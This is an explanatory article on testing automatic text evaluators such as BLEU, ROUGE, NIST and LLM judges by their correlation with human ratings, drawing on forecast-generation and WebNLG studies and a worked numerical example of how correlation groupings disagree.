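# Correlation with human ratings as the test of automatic text evaluators in summarisation and data-to-text

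## How an automatic evaluator is scored against human ratings

An automatic evaluator, usually called a "metric" in the research literature, is a program that gives a machine-generated text a score meant to reflect its quality. Researchers use evaluators to compare systems (the programs or models that write the texts) when paying people to read everything would cost too much or take too long. The scores are useful only to the extent that they agree with human judgments, so researchers test each new evaluator, a process called meta-evaluation. They run the evaluator on texts that people have already rated and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation ranges from −1, where one set falls as the other rises, through 0, where the two have no relation, to 1, where they rise and fall together.

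Much of this work concerns two tasks. Summarisation condenses a document, often a news article, into a few sentences. Data-to-text generation turns structured data, such as a table of forecast wind speeds or a handful of database facts, into prose. In both tasks, many different texts can be good outputs for the same input, so there is no single correct answer to compare an output with.

### Why evaluators exist and why they need a test

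Human ratings take a long time to collect. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues wrote in the IBM paper *BLEU* (2002) that human evaluation of translation systems took weeks or months, while developers wanted to know the effect of changes they made every day. Doddington, in *Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2002), similarly wrote that evaluation had done little for translation research because it needed human judgement, which few projects could fit into their schedules. People are also not perfectly consistent, whereas a program that counts matching words returns the same score on every run. Lin and Hovy, in *Automatic Evaluation of Summaries Using N-gram Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2003), cite a 2001 summarisation contest in which, for 18% of the single-document data, the same judge gave the same pair of summaries more than one score.

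Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) point out in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* that researchers use automatic evaluators during development to decide which ideas work, and that evaluators also determine which research group's system counts as the state of the art. If an evaluator has a blind spot, systems that exploit it will look like improvements.

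It is easy to build blind spots into an automatic evaluator. Suppose one scores a translation by the share of its words that also occur in a human translation of the same sentence. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a program that outputs "the" seven times where the human wrote "The cat is on the mat". All seven words occur in the human version, so the score is 7/7. They fixed this by counting each word only as often as the human used it, which lowers the score to 2/7. This corrects a failure somebody had anticipated, but it leaves others. The same paper mentions that a system loses credit for the perfectly good phrase "East Asian economy" if every human translator happened to write "economy of East Asia". The formula doesn't show how often such cases occur or whether they matter, so one has to compare the scores with what people think of the texts.

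### Four kinds of evaluator

BLEU, the evaluator in the IBM paper, compares a generated text with one or more references, which are texts people have written for the same input. It calculates what share of the generated text's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) also occur in a reference, for n from 1 to 4. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the generated text is shorter than the references.

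ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) does a similar job for summaries. Lin (2004) released it as a package that counts the n-grams, longer word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written ones. "Recall" here means the share of the reference's wording that appears in the summary, whereas BLEU measures the share of the output's wording that appears in the reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words.

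BERTScore, from 2020, does not require words to match exactly. It uses a neural language model called BERT to turn each word or word fragment into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. It then matches each item in one text to the most similar one in the other and combines the similarities, so "doctor" can get credit where the reference has "physician".

A language-model judge is a large language model prompted to rate a text. *G-Eval*, a 2023 design that many later studies copy, lays the prompt out as a form. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) uses the same layout, with an introduction to the task, one criterion such as coherence, some evaluation steps, the text itself, and a blank for the score. The researcher can take the number the model writes, or use the probability the model gives to each possible rating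 to compute a weighted average, which yields finer gradations than whole numbers. A judge needs no reference text, which is an advantage in open-ended tasks because a few references cover very little of the space of acceptable answers, as Lan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations*.

LLM judges resemble human raters, and researchers often give them the same instructions. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), 17 language models rate news summaries on the scale that people had used for the same summaries. Judges need to be tested despite this resemblance. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a position paper, argues that the field may have adopted them before anyone had properly checked them. When researchers do check them, they still mostly correlate the judges' scores with human ratings,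 as Narayanan (2026) notes in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*.

### The human side

People usually rate the texts on a scale of 1 to 5. At the 2008 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), a summarisation contest run by NIST, the US standards agency, the five points were "very poor", "poor", "barely acceptable", "good" and "very good". *Overview of the TAC 2008 Update Summarization Task* (Dang and Owczarzak, 2008) describes two such ratings for each summary, one for its language alone and one for how well both its content and its language met the reader's need for information.

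Most studies have several people rate each text and then average their ratings. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024; NLG is natural language generation) works out how this affects the scale in SummEval, a much-used collection of rated news summaries. Three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5, so the average can take 13 different values. This is still coarse compared with ROUGE or BERTScore, whose scores can fall almost anywhere in their range, so many texts end up with equal human scores.

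Averaging also treats the steps of the scale as equal, though no one knows whether the distance from "barely acceptable" to "good" is the same as the distance from "good" to "very good".

### The table of scores

Gao and colleagues set out the data for a meta-evaluation in a general form. Each of N systems writes a text for each of M inputs. Each text has two scores, xᵢⱼ from the evaluator and zᵢⱼ from humans, where i is the system and j the input. The data fit in a table with a row for each system, a column for each input, and both scores in each cell.

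Collections of human ratings nearly always cover many more inputs than systems. SummEval has 16 systems and 100 articles, and the data-to-text collection WebNLG 2020 has 16 systems and 178 inputs. In both, a correlation across systems is computed from only 16 points, however many inputs the ratings cover.

Turning the table into a single figure requires choosing a coefficient and a grouping. The coefficient is the formula that compares two lists of numbers, and the grouping determines which lists it compares.

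### Three coefficients

Take two lists of n scores, x₁ to xₙ from the evaluator and z₁ to zₙ from people, with averages x̄ and z̄. Pearson's correlation coefficient is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(zᵢ − z̄) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² ]

Each product in the numerator is positive when a text lies above average on both lists or below average on both, and negative when the two disagree. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1 and removes the units, so an evaluator that scores from 0 to 100 can be compared with people who score from 1 to 5. Pearson's r reaches 1 only if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, so a perfect evaluator must match the relative spacing of the human ratings as well as their order. Because the deviations are multiplied, a single extreme score can change the result a lot.

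Spearman's coefficient throws the spacing away. Replace each score by its rank in its own list, let dᵢ be the difference between the two ranks of text i, and

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [ n(n² − 1) ]

This short form is exact when no scores are equal. When some are, the coefficient is Pearson's r computed on the ranks. Any evaluator that ranks the texts in the same order as the human raters gets a coefficient of 1, whatever the gaps between its scores. The formula squares the rank differences, so one text ten places out of position lowers the coefficient as much as a hundred texts each one place out.

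Kendall's tau works on pairs. Take every possible pair of texts and ask whether the evaluator and the people put the same one on top. In the version that most studies use, tau-b, P is the number of pairs in the same order and Q the number in opposite order, while T counts the pairs that tie in the evaluator's scores only and U the pairs that tie in the human scores only:

τ = (P − Q) / √[ (P + Q + T)(P + Q + U) ]

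Without ties, the denominator of tau is the number of pairs, so a tau of 0.6 means that the evaluator and people agree on 80% of pairs and disagree on 20%. Researchers disagree about how to count ties. Deutsch and colleagues chose tau for their work on summarisation because researchers mostly use an evaluator to decide which of two systems is better, and tau counts those decisions.

Suppose people rate four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the evaluator scores them 1, 2, 3 and 100. Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ are both 1 because the evaluator ranks the texts in the same order as people do. Pearson's r is only 0.79 because the scores don't rise in a straight line with the ratings.

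The coefficients can differ much more on real data. Lin and Hovy scored summaries by the four-word sequences they shared with a human summary, leaving out very common words, and compared the results with human scores for the systems in a 2001 contest. On 100-word summaries of single documents, Spearman's coefficient was 0.505 and Pearson's was 0.016. The evaluator put the systems in partly the right order, but the gaps between its scores had almost no linear relation to the gaps between the human scores. It would therefore look middling or useless depending on which coefficient was reported.

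### Four groupings

The grouping matters at least as much. Write c for whichever coefficient one has chosen.

| Grouping | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| System-level | Average each system's scores over all M inputs, then one correlation across the N pairs of averages: c(x̄ᵢ, z̄ᵢ), over all i | Does the evaluator order whole systems as people do? |
| Input-level | For each input, a correlation across the N systems, then the average over inputs: (1/M) Σⱼ c(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ over all i) | Given several texts for the same input, does it prefer the ones people prefer? |
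| Item-level | For each system, a correlation across the M inputs, then the average over systems: (1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ over all j) | Does it find the inputs on which a given system did well or badly? |
| Global | One correlation across all N × M texts: c(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ), over all i and j | Do its scores follow human ratings across texts of every origin? |

The relevant row of this table depends on the task. Someone ranking summarisation systems needs the system-level figure. A developer whose model writes ten summaries of an article and keeps the best one needs the input-level figure, because all the comparisons are between summaries of the same article. A newspaper that has already chosen its system and wants to catch the worst summaries before publication needs the item-level figure. The global figure is relevant when a fixed pass mark, such as "reject anything below 40", is applied to texts whatever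 their source.

The global figure is also the hardest to interpret, because it mixes variation between systems with variation among texts from the same system. Suppose an evaluator gave every text from a system the same score and ranked the systems in the right order. Its global correlation would be positive as long as people liked some systems better than others, but its scores would not distinguish a system's good summaries from its bad ones.

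Another possible grouping averages the scores over the systems for each input and correlates the M pairs of averages. Gao and colleagues exclude it because it may only reflect how difficult the inputs are.

Gao and colleagues complain that some papers do not make clear which grouping they used. The same term can also refer to different groupings. At WMT, the yearly machine translation conference, "segment-level" correlations covered three groupings in 2022 but only one in 2021 and 2023. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the studies that introduced the well-known evaluators and listed the correlations each used to support its evaluator. The BLEU study used Pearson's coefficient across systems, the ROUGE study used all three coefficients across systems, and the BERTScore study used Pearson's and Kendall's, both across systems and on single segments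 of text. The studies generally reported good correlations, but their figures cannot be compared with one another because the studies differ in task, data and method.

### A worked example with nine texts

Three systems, A, B and C, each write a text for three inputs. Each cell below shows the evaluator's score, then the human rating.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
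| System A | 10 / 2 | 31 / 1 | 33 / 3 | 24.67 / 2 |
| System B | 30 / 3 | 29 / 2 | 31 / 4 | 30.00 / 3 |
| System C | 50 / 4 | 27 / 3 | 29 / 5 | 35.33 / 4 |

On every input, the human raters scored C one point above B and B one point above A. The evaluator's scores give the same order on input 1 and the reverse order on inputs 2 and 3.

At the system level, the human averages are 2, 3 and 4, and the evaluator's averages are 24.67, 30 and 35.33. Both sets rise in equal steps, so the three points lie on a straight line and Pearson's r is 1.00.

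Input-level correlation is the average of the correlations for each input. On input 1, the evaluator's scores of 10, 30 and 50 and the human ratings of 2, 3 and 4 have a correlation of 1. On input 2, the scores of 31, 29 and 27 and the ratings of 1, 2 and 3 have a correlation of −1. Input 3 also has a correlation of −1, so the average is −0.33.

At the item level, the correlation is calculated for each system and then averaged. For system A, the human ratings of 2, 1 and 3 differ from their average by 0, −1 and 1, and the evaluator's scores of 10, 31 and 33 differ from theirs by −14.67, 6.33 and 8.33. The products of these differences add up to 2 and the denominator is √(2 × 324.67), about 25.5, so the correlation is 0.08. System C's correlation is also 0.08. System B, with scores of 30, 29 and 31 against ratings of 3, 2 and 4, has a correlation of 1. The average of the three is 0.39.

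For the global correlation, the average evaluator score over all nine texts is 30 and the average rating is 3. The products of the deviations add up to 38 and the denominator is √(822 × 12), about 99.3, so the correlation is 0.38.

The same eighteen numbers therefore support the verdicts "perfect", "worse than useless" and "weak but positive", even with Pearson's coefficient used each time. Using a different coefficient would also change some of the figures. At item level, Spearman's gives 0.67 and Kendall's 0.56, compared with 0.39 for Pearson's.

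The perfect figure comes entirely from input 1, where the evaluator correctly scores C 40 points above A. On each of the other two inputs, it wrongly scores C 4 points below A. Averaging uses raw points, so C's average is (40 − 4 − 4) / 3 = 10.67 points higher than A's. The input-level figure differs because Pearson's formula rescales the scores for each input before the averaging, so a spread of 40 points counts no more than a spread of 4.

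The system-level correlation of 1.00 is fragile. If the evaluator's scores on input 1 keep their order but narrow to 28, 30 and 32, the system averages become 30.67, 30 and 29.33, and the correlation drops to −1.00. The sign flips at a spread of 8 points (26, 30, 34), where all three systems average 30 and the correlation is undefined. The input-level correlation stays at −0.33 throughout, because the evaluator still ranks the texts on each input in the same order.

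For somebody who only wants to know which system is best, the averages still gave the right answer. Papineni and colleagues defended BLEU in this way, arguing that it only had to match human judgement when averaged over a whole test corpus, because errors on single sentences would cancel out ("quantity leads to quality"). With hundreds of inputs, one unusual input distorts the average much less than it does here with three. But this defence holds only if the errors do cancel. Papineni and colleagues relied on BLEU treating all systems alike, and on references from several translators with different styles. If an evaluator favours one system's phrasing on most inputs, adding inputs makes the average more precise but leaves the bias in place.

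### From machine translation to the summarisation contests

The practice of validating evaluators this way took hold in machine translation. Doddington records that IBM described its method in July 2001 at a Philadelphia meeting of TIDES, a US government research programme on language technology. People were impressed less by the formula, which is simple, than by the strong correlation with human judgement that IBM showed along with it. The US defence research agency DARPA then had NIST build an evaluation service on the same principle. In its plan for the 2002 translation evaluation, NIST (2002) kept both human ratings of adequacy and fluency and automatic n-gram scores.

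The BLEU paper's evidence was small by later standards. It compared five "systems" translating from Chinese into English: three commercial programs and two human translators, one of whom was a native speaker of neither language. Ten native English speakers and ten native Chinese speakers living in the United States rated 250 translations from 1 to 5. Across the five systems, BLEU's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with the English speakers' ratings and 0.96 with the Chinese speakers'. Much of that correlation comes from the large gap between the human translators, who scored 0.19 and 0.26 on BLEU, and the programs, the best of which scored 0.09. But BLEU also ranked the three programs in the right order, including two that were close together.

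Later studies had mixed results. *Correlation of Automatic and Manual Metrics*, an annotated bibliography of the early work, lists a 2003 study by Coughlin that supported BLEU in 124 evaluations, mostly of European languages. It also lists a study by Akiba and colleagues from the same year that found a strong correlation only among systems of a similar type. From 2007, WMT ran a yearly contest for evaluators, judging them by their correlation with human ratings, at first Spearman's. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that BLEU's correlation with human scores for English and German changed every year from 2006 to 2016, though BLEU itself had hardly changed. The set of systems had changed, and in the early years it included strong rule-based programs, which tended to get low BLEU scores.

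Papineni and colleagues had suggested that BLEU might suit summarisation, and Lin and Hovy tested this on results from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly contest that NIST had started. DUC assessors compared each system's summary with a human-written one and marked how much of the content it covered. On the 2001 single-document summaries, unaltered BLEU had a Spearman correlation with the human marks of 0.66 with one reference and 0.82 with three, across 11 systems, two people and a simple baseline. Measuring the share of the reference's individual words that appeared in the summary gave a higher correlation, reaching 0.99 when common words were left out. ROUGE grew out of this work. Lin and Hovy also set the rule that automatic evaluations "should correlate highly, positively, and consistently with human assessments". They added that when two systems' automatic scores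 differ by a statistically significant amount, their human scores usually should too, a condition that later studies have mostly dropped.

TAC, DUC's successor, continued this practice. In 2008, it received 71 sets of summaries on 48 topics from 33 teams. TAC scored all of them with ROUGE, and human assessors rated the 57 that the teams had marked as their first or second priority. One of the human measures was the Pyramid score, which gives a summary credit for each fact it contains, with more credit for facts that appear in more of the four human-written summaries. Dang and Owczarzak report a Pearson correlation of 0.946 between ROUGE-2 and the Pyramid score across the systems. Across the eight people who had written the reference summaries, the correlation was 0.276. That figure is very uncertain with only eight people, but a narrow range of quality does not explain it, since their Pyramid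 scores were spread about as widely as the systems'.

In these contests the test sets were small enough for assessors to read every summary from the systems they judged, so an evaluator's average score over the judged summaries was also its average over the whole test set. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the standard system-level calculation is left over from that time. SummEval takes its articles from a test set of 11,490 CNN and Daily Mail news stories, and its raters read summaries of 100 of them. Researchers who publish a ROUGE score for a new system compute it on all 11,490, while the usual correlation between ROUGE and human ratings is calculated from ROUGE averages over the 100.

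## Weather forecasts: agreement on wording but not on content

By 2006, some data-to-text researchers had borrowed BLEU from machine translation because it cost far less than recruiting readers. Belz and Reiter (2006) knew of no study showing that BLEU scores agreed with readers' opinions of data-to-text systems. In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of NLG Systems*, they tested for this agreement on a very narrow kind of text, wind forecasts for offshore oil rigs.

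### Five generators and thirty readers

The data came from the SumTime project, which had collected 1,045 forecasts by five professional forecasters and the numerical predictions they had worked from. Belz and Reiter used only the first wind description in each morning forecast. The one for 5 October 2000 reads "SSW 16-20 gradually backing SSE then falling variable 4-8 by late evening", meaning that a south-south-westerly wind of 16 to 20 knots gradually turns anticlockwise and then drops. Apart from numbers and wind directions, the whole collection uses only about 90 word forms.

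Five programs wrote these descriptions from the same list of directions, speeds and times, which was taken from the forecaster's own text. SumTime-Hybrid followed rules its developers wrote by hand. The other four shared a set of rules called pCRU and differed in how they chose among the options those rules allowed. At each step, the "greedy" version chose the option that was most common in the forecasters' texts. "Roulette" drew options at random in proportion to how common they were, so its wording varied. "2gram" picked the sentence with the most typical word pairs, and "random" ignored frequency.

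Nine people with experience reading rig forecasts and 21 people without it rated the texts from 0 to 5, using a single score for readability, clarity and general appropriateness. Only the experts saw the weather data. Two meteorologists supplied the reference texts by rewriting the original forecasts.

The automatic evaluators were BLEU, a version of ROUGE, a simple edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) and NIST. NIST, Doddington's adaptation of BLEU, gives more credit for matching rare word sequences, on the assumption that they carry more information.

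### A correlation above 0.8 from five systems

NIST had the highest system-level Pearson correlation with the human ratings, at 0.825 for experts and 0.836 for non-experts. The corresponding correlations were 0.79 and 0.81 for BLEU, 0.61 and 0.53 for ROUGE, and 0.58 and 0.63 for edit distance.

Each of these figures comes from five data points, one per generator. With so few, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.825 runs from about −0.2 to 0.99. Much of the correlation also depends on pCRU-random, which every evaluator and both groups of readers ranked last. Without it, NIST's correlation with the experts, calculated from the published averages, is 0.70.

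Both groups of readers liked SumTime-Hybrid best, but NIST and all the other automatic evaluators gave pCRU-greedy the highest score. A developer who used NIST to pick the best of the five would have picked the wrong one, despite the correlation above 0.8.

Belz and Reiter concluded that the evaluators were biased towards generators that choose the most frequent wording. When the wind changed at midnight, forecasters usually wrote "later" (837 times in the corpus) or "by late evening" (327), and less often "by midnight" (184). SumTime-Hybrid used "by midnight" because readers disliked "later", which has another meaning in a different type of forecast, and were unsure how to interpret phrases with "evening". This made the text better for readers but reduced its overlap with the forecasters' wording. The evaluators also gave pCRU-roulette lower scores for varying its phrasing, which the readers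 didn't seem to mind. Extra reference texts help only up to a point, because one phrase will still be the most common and using any other will still lower the score.

The mechanism is convincing because it follows from how overlap is calculated, but the evidence that readers preferred SumTime-Hybrid to pCRU-greedy is weaker. In a later reanalysis, *An Investigation into the Validity of Some Metrics*, Reiter and Belz (2009) found no significant difference between the experts' average ratings, which were 3.82 for SumTime-Hybrid and 3.59 for pCRU-greedy. The experts had also not all rated the same number of texts from each system. One unusually generous expert rated four texts from pCRU-greedy and only one from SumTime-Hybrid, which may have narrowed the gap.

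The 2006 study also found that NIST predicted the experts' average opinion slightly better than a typical single expert did (0.822 against 0.799). It suggested that NIST might be the more accurate choice when good reference texts exist but only one or two experts are available. But each expert read only 18 texts, about three per system, while NIST scored every text from every system. An expert who had read all the texts might well have predicted the average better.

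### Separate ratings for clarity and accuracy

The 2009 study added reference texts from a third meteorologist to the original experiment. NIST's correlation with the experts' ratings was then 0.836 over the five generators, but only 0.534 when the forecasters' original texts were included as a sixth system. The originals scored far higher on NIST than any other system because the references were rewrites of them, but the experts ranked them third. Reiter and Belz say they decided to leave the originals out after seeing the data.

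They then ran a new experiment in which the texts could also differ in content. It compared seven sources of text: the full SumTime program, which decides what to report from the raw weather data; a simple template method that one of the forecasters had sketched as a flowchart; SumTime-Hybrid; three pCRU versions; and the forecasters' originals. Fourteen new experts saw the data and rated each text once for clarity and readability and once for accuracy and appropriateness. This time the three meteorologists wrote their reference texts directly from the data.

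| Evaluator | Clarity, all 7 sources | Accuracy, all 7 sources | Clarity, 5 sources with the same content | Accuracy, 5 sources with the same content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.70 | −0.12 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| BLEU | 0.58 | −0.28 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.40 | −0.38 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Edit distance | 0.57 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.61 |

The experts rated SumTime the most accurate source and the template method the second most accurate. NIST placed them fifth and last.

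The high figures for clarity are uncertain, because 0.96 is another correlation over five points with pCRU-random far below the rest. Without pCRU-random, NIST's correlation with clarity is 0.55. The near-zero figure for accuracy is just as uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 0.7, and leaving out the template method changes the correlation from −0.12 to 0.13. Seven sources are too few to show that NIST is unrelated to accuracy, but they do show that its scores can be badly wrong for particular systems, including the best one.

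Reiter and Belz also checked the evaluators without using correlation. They listed the pairs of sources whose human ratings differed significantly and counted how often each evaluator ranked the better one higher. NIST and BLEU ranked all three such pairs correctly for clarity, but only one of four for accuracy. SumTime was the more accurate source in all four, so the accuracy result is evidence about only one system, though it agrees with the correlations.

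None of the correlations in the study would be significant under a strict test that corrected for the number of evaluators tried. Reiter and Belz thought the correlations were real but wanted larger experiments to confirm them. The order of the top systems also changed between the two experiments. In the second, readers found pCRU-greedy slightly clearer than SumTime-Hybrid, while NIST scored SumTime-Hybrid higher. Both results reversed those from 2006.

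Stent and colleagues (2005) found the opposite pattern for computer-written paraphrases, where evaluators correlated with how well a paraphrase kept the meaning but not with how fluent it was. Reiter and Belz suspect that the choice of reference explains this. Stent and colleagues used the original sentence as the only reference, so a program that changed very little would score well and also keep the meaning.

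### How one wrong figure escapes

Suppose the data show a south-westerly wind of 15 knots rising to 35 by midnight, and the reference text is

*SW 15 knots increasing 35 knots by late evening*

One program writes "SW 15 knots increasing 25 knots by late evening". Eight of its nine words and six of its eight word pairs match the reference. Another writes "SW 15 knots rising to 35 knots by midnight", which is correct and arguably clearer, but only six of its nine words and four of its eight word pairs match. An evaluator that counts matches will therefore give the first forecast a higher score, even though it understates the wind by 10 knots and would leave a crew unprepared for a gale.

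The overlap score doesn't distinguish harmful mismatches from harmless ones. Replacing "35" with "25" loses one matching word, and so does replacing "increasing" with "rising". NIST gives extra credit for rare sequences, but this doesn't solve the problem because a phrase can be rare without being important.

When every program reports the same facts, most of the differences in overlap come from wording, and a program whose phrases resemble a forecaster's will often read well. NIST and BLEU did best in this situation. When programs choose their own content, a low score may reflect an error or a different but equally good choice of what to mention. Even the meteorologists, writing from the same data for 6 October 2000, disagreed about content, describing the opening wind as "N-NW 12-17", "NW-NNW 12-15" and "W-NNW 12-16". SumTime's forecast for that day also gave times for two later changes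 of direction, where one of the references had a single change "later". The second change, to a south-south-westerly wind by midnight, may help a reader, but neither "SSW" nor "midnight" appears in that reference.

### Ratings and usefulness

Rig crews read forecasts to plan their work, so the best test of a forecast is whether they plan well with it. Both forecast studies instead used people's opinions of the texts as the standard. Reiter and Belz called this a major weakness of their work but said they could not afford a study of decisions. Such a study typically cost about £20,000 and took six months, and one trial of computer-written letters to smokers had cost £75,000. Volunteers were also harder to find for a study of evaluation methods. Recruiting the 23 experts for the two experiments took several months, whereas 72 people had signed up within weeks to test SumTime itself.

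That earlier test, reported in *Choosing Words in Computer-Generated Weather Forecasts* (Reiter, Sripada and colleagues, 2005), suggested that forecast users preferred SumTime's texts to human-written ones, partly for their choice of words. Reiter and Belz report that when readers in the test found one forecast easier to read and the other more accurate, they judged the more accurate one more appropriate overall in 55% of cases and the more readable one in 18%, which makes NIST's failure on accuracy more serious.

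Almost nobody had tested evaluators against outcomes. In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) searched the main archive of language-processing papers and found 34 that reported a total of 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations. He took his thresholds from medicine, where researchers have the same problem when they judge a drug by a blood test instead of by how long patients live. He counted a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, and anything lower as low or negative. Most correlations were medium or high for whole machine translation systems, but they were poor for single translations. For systems that generate text from data or other non-linguistic input, correlations were poor for both whole systems and single texts.

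Reiter also reports that BLEU's correlation with human rankings of German-to-English news translation at WMT was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. Only one of the 34 papers compared whole systems' BLEU scores with how well people performed a task, and none compared them with outcomes from real-world use.

The one exception was *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation* (Belz and Gatt, 2008). Fifteen systems produced short descriptions meant to single out one object or person from a set, and readers clicked on the picture they thought each description referred to. Belz and Gatt measured how long readers took to read each description, how long they took to find the picture, and how many errors they made. None of the automatic evaluators that compared the descriptions with human-written ones predicted better performance. The only significant correlation, 0.54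 between NIST and reading time, was in the wrong direction, as readers took longer to read descriptions from systems with higher NIST scores.

Fifteen systems are better evidence than five forecast generators, but a correlation across 15 systems must exceed about 0.5 to be significant, so a modest one could have gone undetected. The systems' error rates also did not differ significantly, so there was little variation in that measure for the evaluators to predict.

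Human ratings were a better guide to usefulness on a similar task a year later. In *The TUNA-REG challenge 2009*, Belz, Kow and Gatt evaluated six systems and two sets of human-written descriptions. According to Reiter and Belz, readers identified the right target more often when judges had rated a system's content highly, and faster when judges had rated its language highly. This gives some support to using ratings as a proxy for usefulness, at least for tasks as simple as finding a picture.

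On harder decisions, people's preferences can mislead. Reiter and Belz describe a 2005 experiment by Law and colleagues with data from newborns in intensive care. Participants preferred graphs to written summaries but made correct decisions more often with the summaries. Gkatzia, Lemon and Rieser (2016) found something similar with weather forecasts in *Natural Language Generation enhances human decision-making with uncertain information*. In their game, 442 adults used forecasts to decide where to send an ice-cream seller. Players who saw only computer-written text were less confident than those who saw only graphs (66% against 78.5%) but earned more points (101 on average against 81). The gain came mostly from the women, and the payout depended partly on players' declared confidence, so the points don't measure only how good the decisions were. Even so, ranking the two formats by players'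 confidence would have put them in the wrong order.

A summary's usefulness also depends on the task. Pu, Gao and Wan (2023), in *Is Summary Useful or Not?*, gave people news summaries from eight systems and had them answer questions about the article, assign it to topics, or judge how similar two articles were. GPT-3's summaries ranked near the top for assigning topics and near the bottom for answering questions. Pu and colleagues compared 14 automatic evaluators with the readers' performance. ROUGE-1 had system-level correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 with the question-answering measures, but only 0.40 to 0.56 with the measures for the other two tasks.

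The figures for one set of questions are high partly because the researchers wrote those questions from the same reference summaries that ROUGE uses. But ROUGE-1 also reached 0.89 or more on questions written from the full articles, so it does seem to track how many answerable details a summary contains. The low figures for topics may be weak evidence about ROUGE. Readers got between 88% and 90% of the topic choices right whichever system had written the summary, so there was hardly any difference for an evaluator to detect.

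The generators in the forecast studies and the scores they received are long out of date. But one problem the studies exposed has become more common, because systems now often write as well as the people who supply the references. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, says that comparison with human-written references no longer works well for such texts, and that readability ratings are less useful now that nearly everything language models write is fluent.

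*Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (Huang, Wang and Chen, 2025) gives an example from finance, in which three experienced investors chose stocks using either a journalist's morning briefing or one written by GPT-4o. All three predicted price movements more accurately with GPT-4o's briefings, so an evaluator that scored texts by their similarity to the journalist's would have favoured the less useful text. Three investors is a very small sample, and Huang and colleagues did not calculate how any evaluator's scores related to the investors' results.

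Reiter says that studies of real-world effects are still rare, and points to a 2026 medical trial by Bean and colleagues as an example to follow. In the trial, language models answered health questions well when given a written description of the case or when another language model played the patient. They did much worse with real people, who often described their problems confusingly.

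## WebNLG: whole systems and single texts give different answers

Reiter and Belz correlated evaluators with readers' ratings only across whole forecast generators. They left out single forecasts because, they wrote, BLEU-type evaluators "are not intended to be meaningful for individual sentences". Researchers with only one or two systems to test could not correlate across systems, so they correlated scores on single texts. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, noted that a recent survey had called the results of correlation studies inconsistent without mentioning that some compared systems and others compared sentences. Shimorina then calculated both kinds of correlation on one set of ratings from the WebNLG Challenge.

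### Turning facts into sentences

Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *The WebNLG Challenge*, describe a contest in which systems turn small sets of facts into English. Each fact is a "triple" of subject, relation and object, taken from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. One input in the collection has two triples:

- Abilene Regional Airport | city served | Abilene, Texas
- Abilene, Texas | is part of | Texas

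A good output would be "Abilene Regional Airport serves Abilene, a city in Texas." The input fixes the content, and the system decides what to call each thing, which facts to combine in a sentence, and which words to use. This resembles the forecast experiments in which every generator reported the same facts, except that a WebNLG system may also drop or garble a fact.

For the human ratings, the researchers sampled 223 inputs of one to five triples from 15 categories, such as buildings, cities and artists. Nine systems had each written a text for every input, for a total of 2,007 texts. Crowdworkers rated the texts on a three-point scale for semantic adequacy (whether the text conveys the facts), grammaticality and fluency. Each text got three ratings, and a program filtered out unreliable raters.

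Researchers still use these ratings. *BLEURT* (2020) introduced a neural evaluator that can learn from part of them, and in *XQDT* (August 2026), Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent used them to test an evaluator that checks a text fact by fact. However, *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that raters tended to mark down accurate texts that were ungrammatical or badly organised, so the ratings for semantic adequacy partly measure the quality of the writing.

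### One significant correlation out of nine

Shimorina tested BLEU, METEOR and TER, comparing each text with an average of three references. Unlike BLEU, METEOR also gives credit for matching word stems and synonyms. TER counts the edits needed to turn the text into the reference, so a lower score is better, and the table omits the minus sign from TER's correlations. All the coefficients are Spearman's.

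| Evaluator | Nine systems: semantic adequacy | Nine systems: grammaticality, fluency | Single texts: semantic adequacy | Single texts: grammaticality, fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METEOR | significant (p < 0.001) | not significant | 0.73 | 0.49 to 0.59 |
| BLEU | not significant | not significant | 0.59 | 0.49 to 0.59 |
| TER | not significant | not significant | 0.49 to 0.59 | 0.49 to 0.59 |

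All nine correlations between an evaluator and a human rating were significant on single texts, but only one was significant across systems. BLEU, for example, correlated significantly and moderately with semantic adequacy on single texts, but the correlation across systems was not significant.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a correlation can be high without being significant. With nine systems, Spearman's coefficient has to reach about 0.7 to be significant, and more if one corrects for testing several pairings. BLEU's 0.59 across 2,007 texts is very strong evidence of a relation, but the same coefficient across nine systems would not be significant. METEOR's system-level correlation with semantic adequacy must have been about 0.9 or higher to reach p < 0.001.

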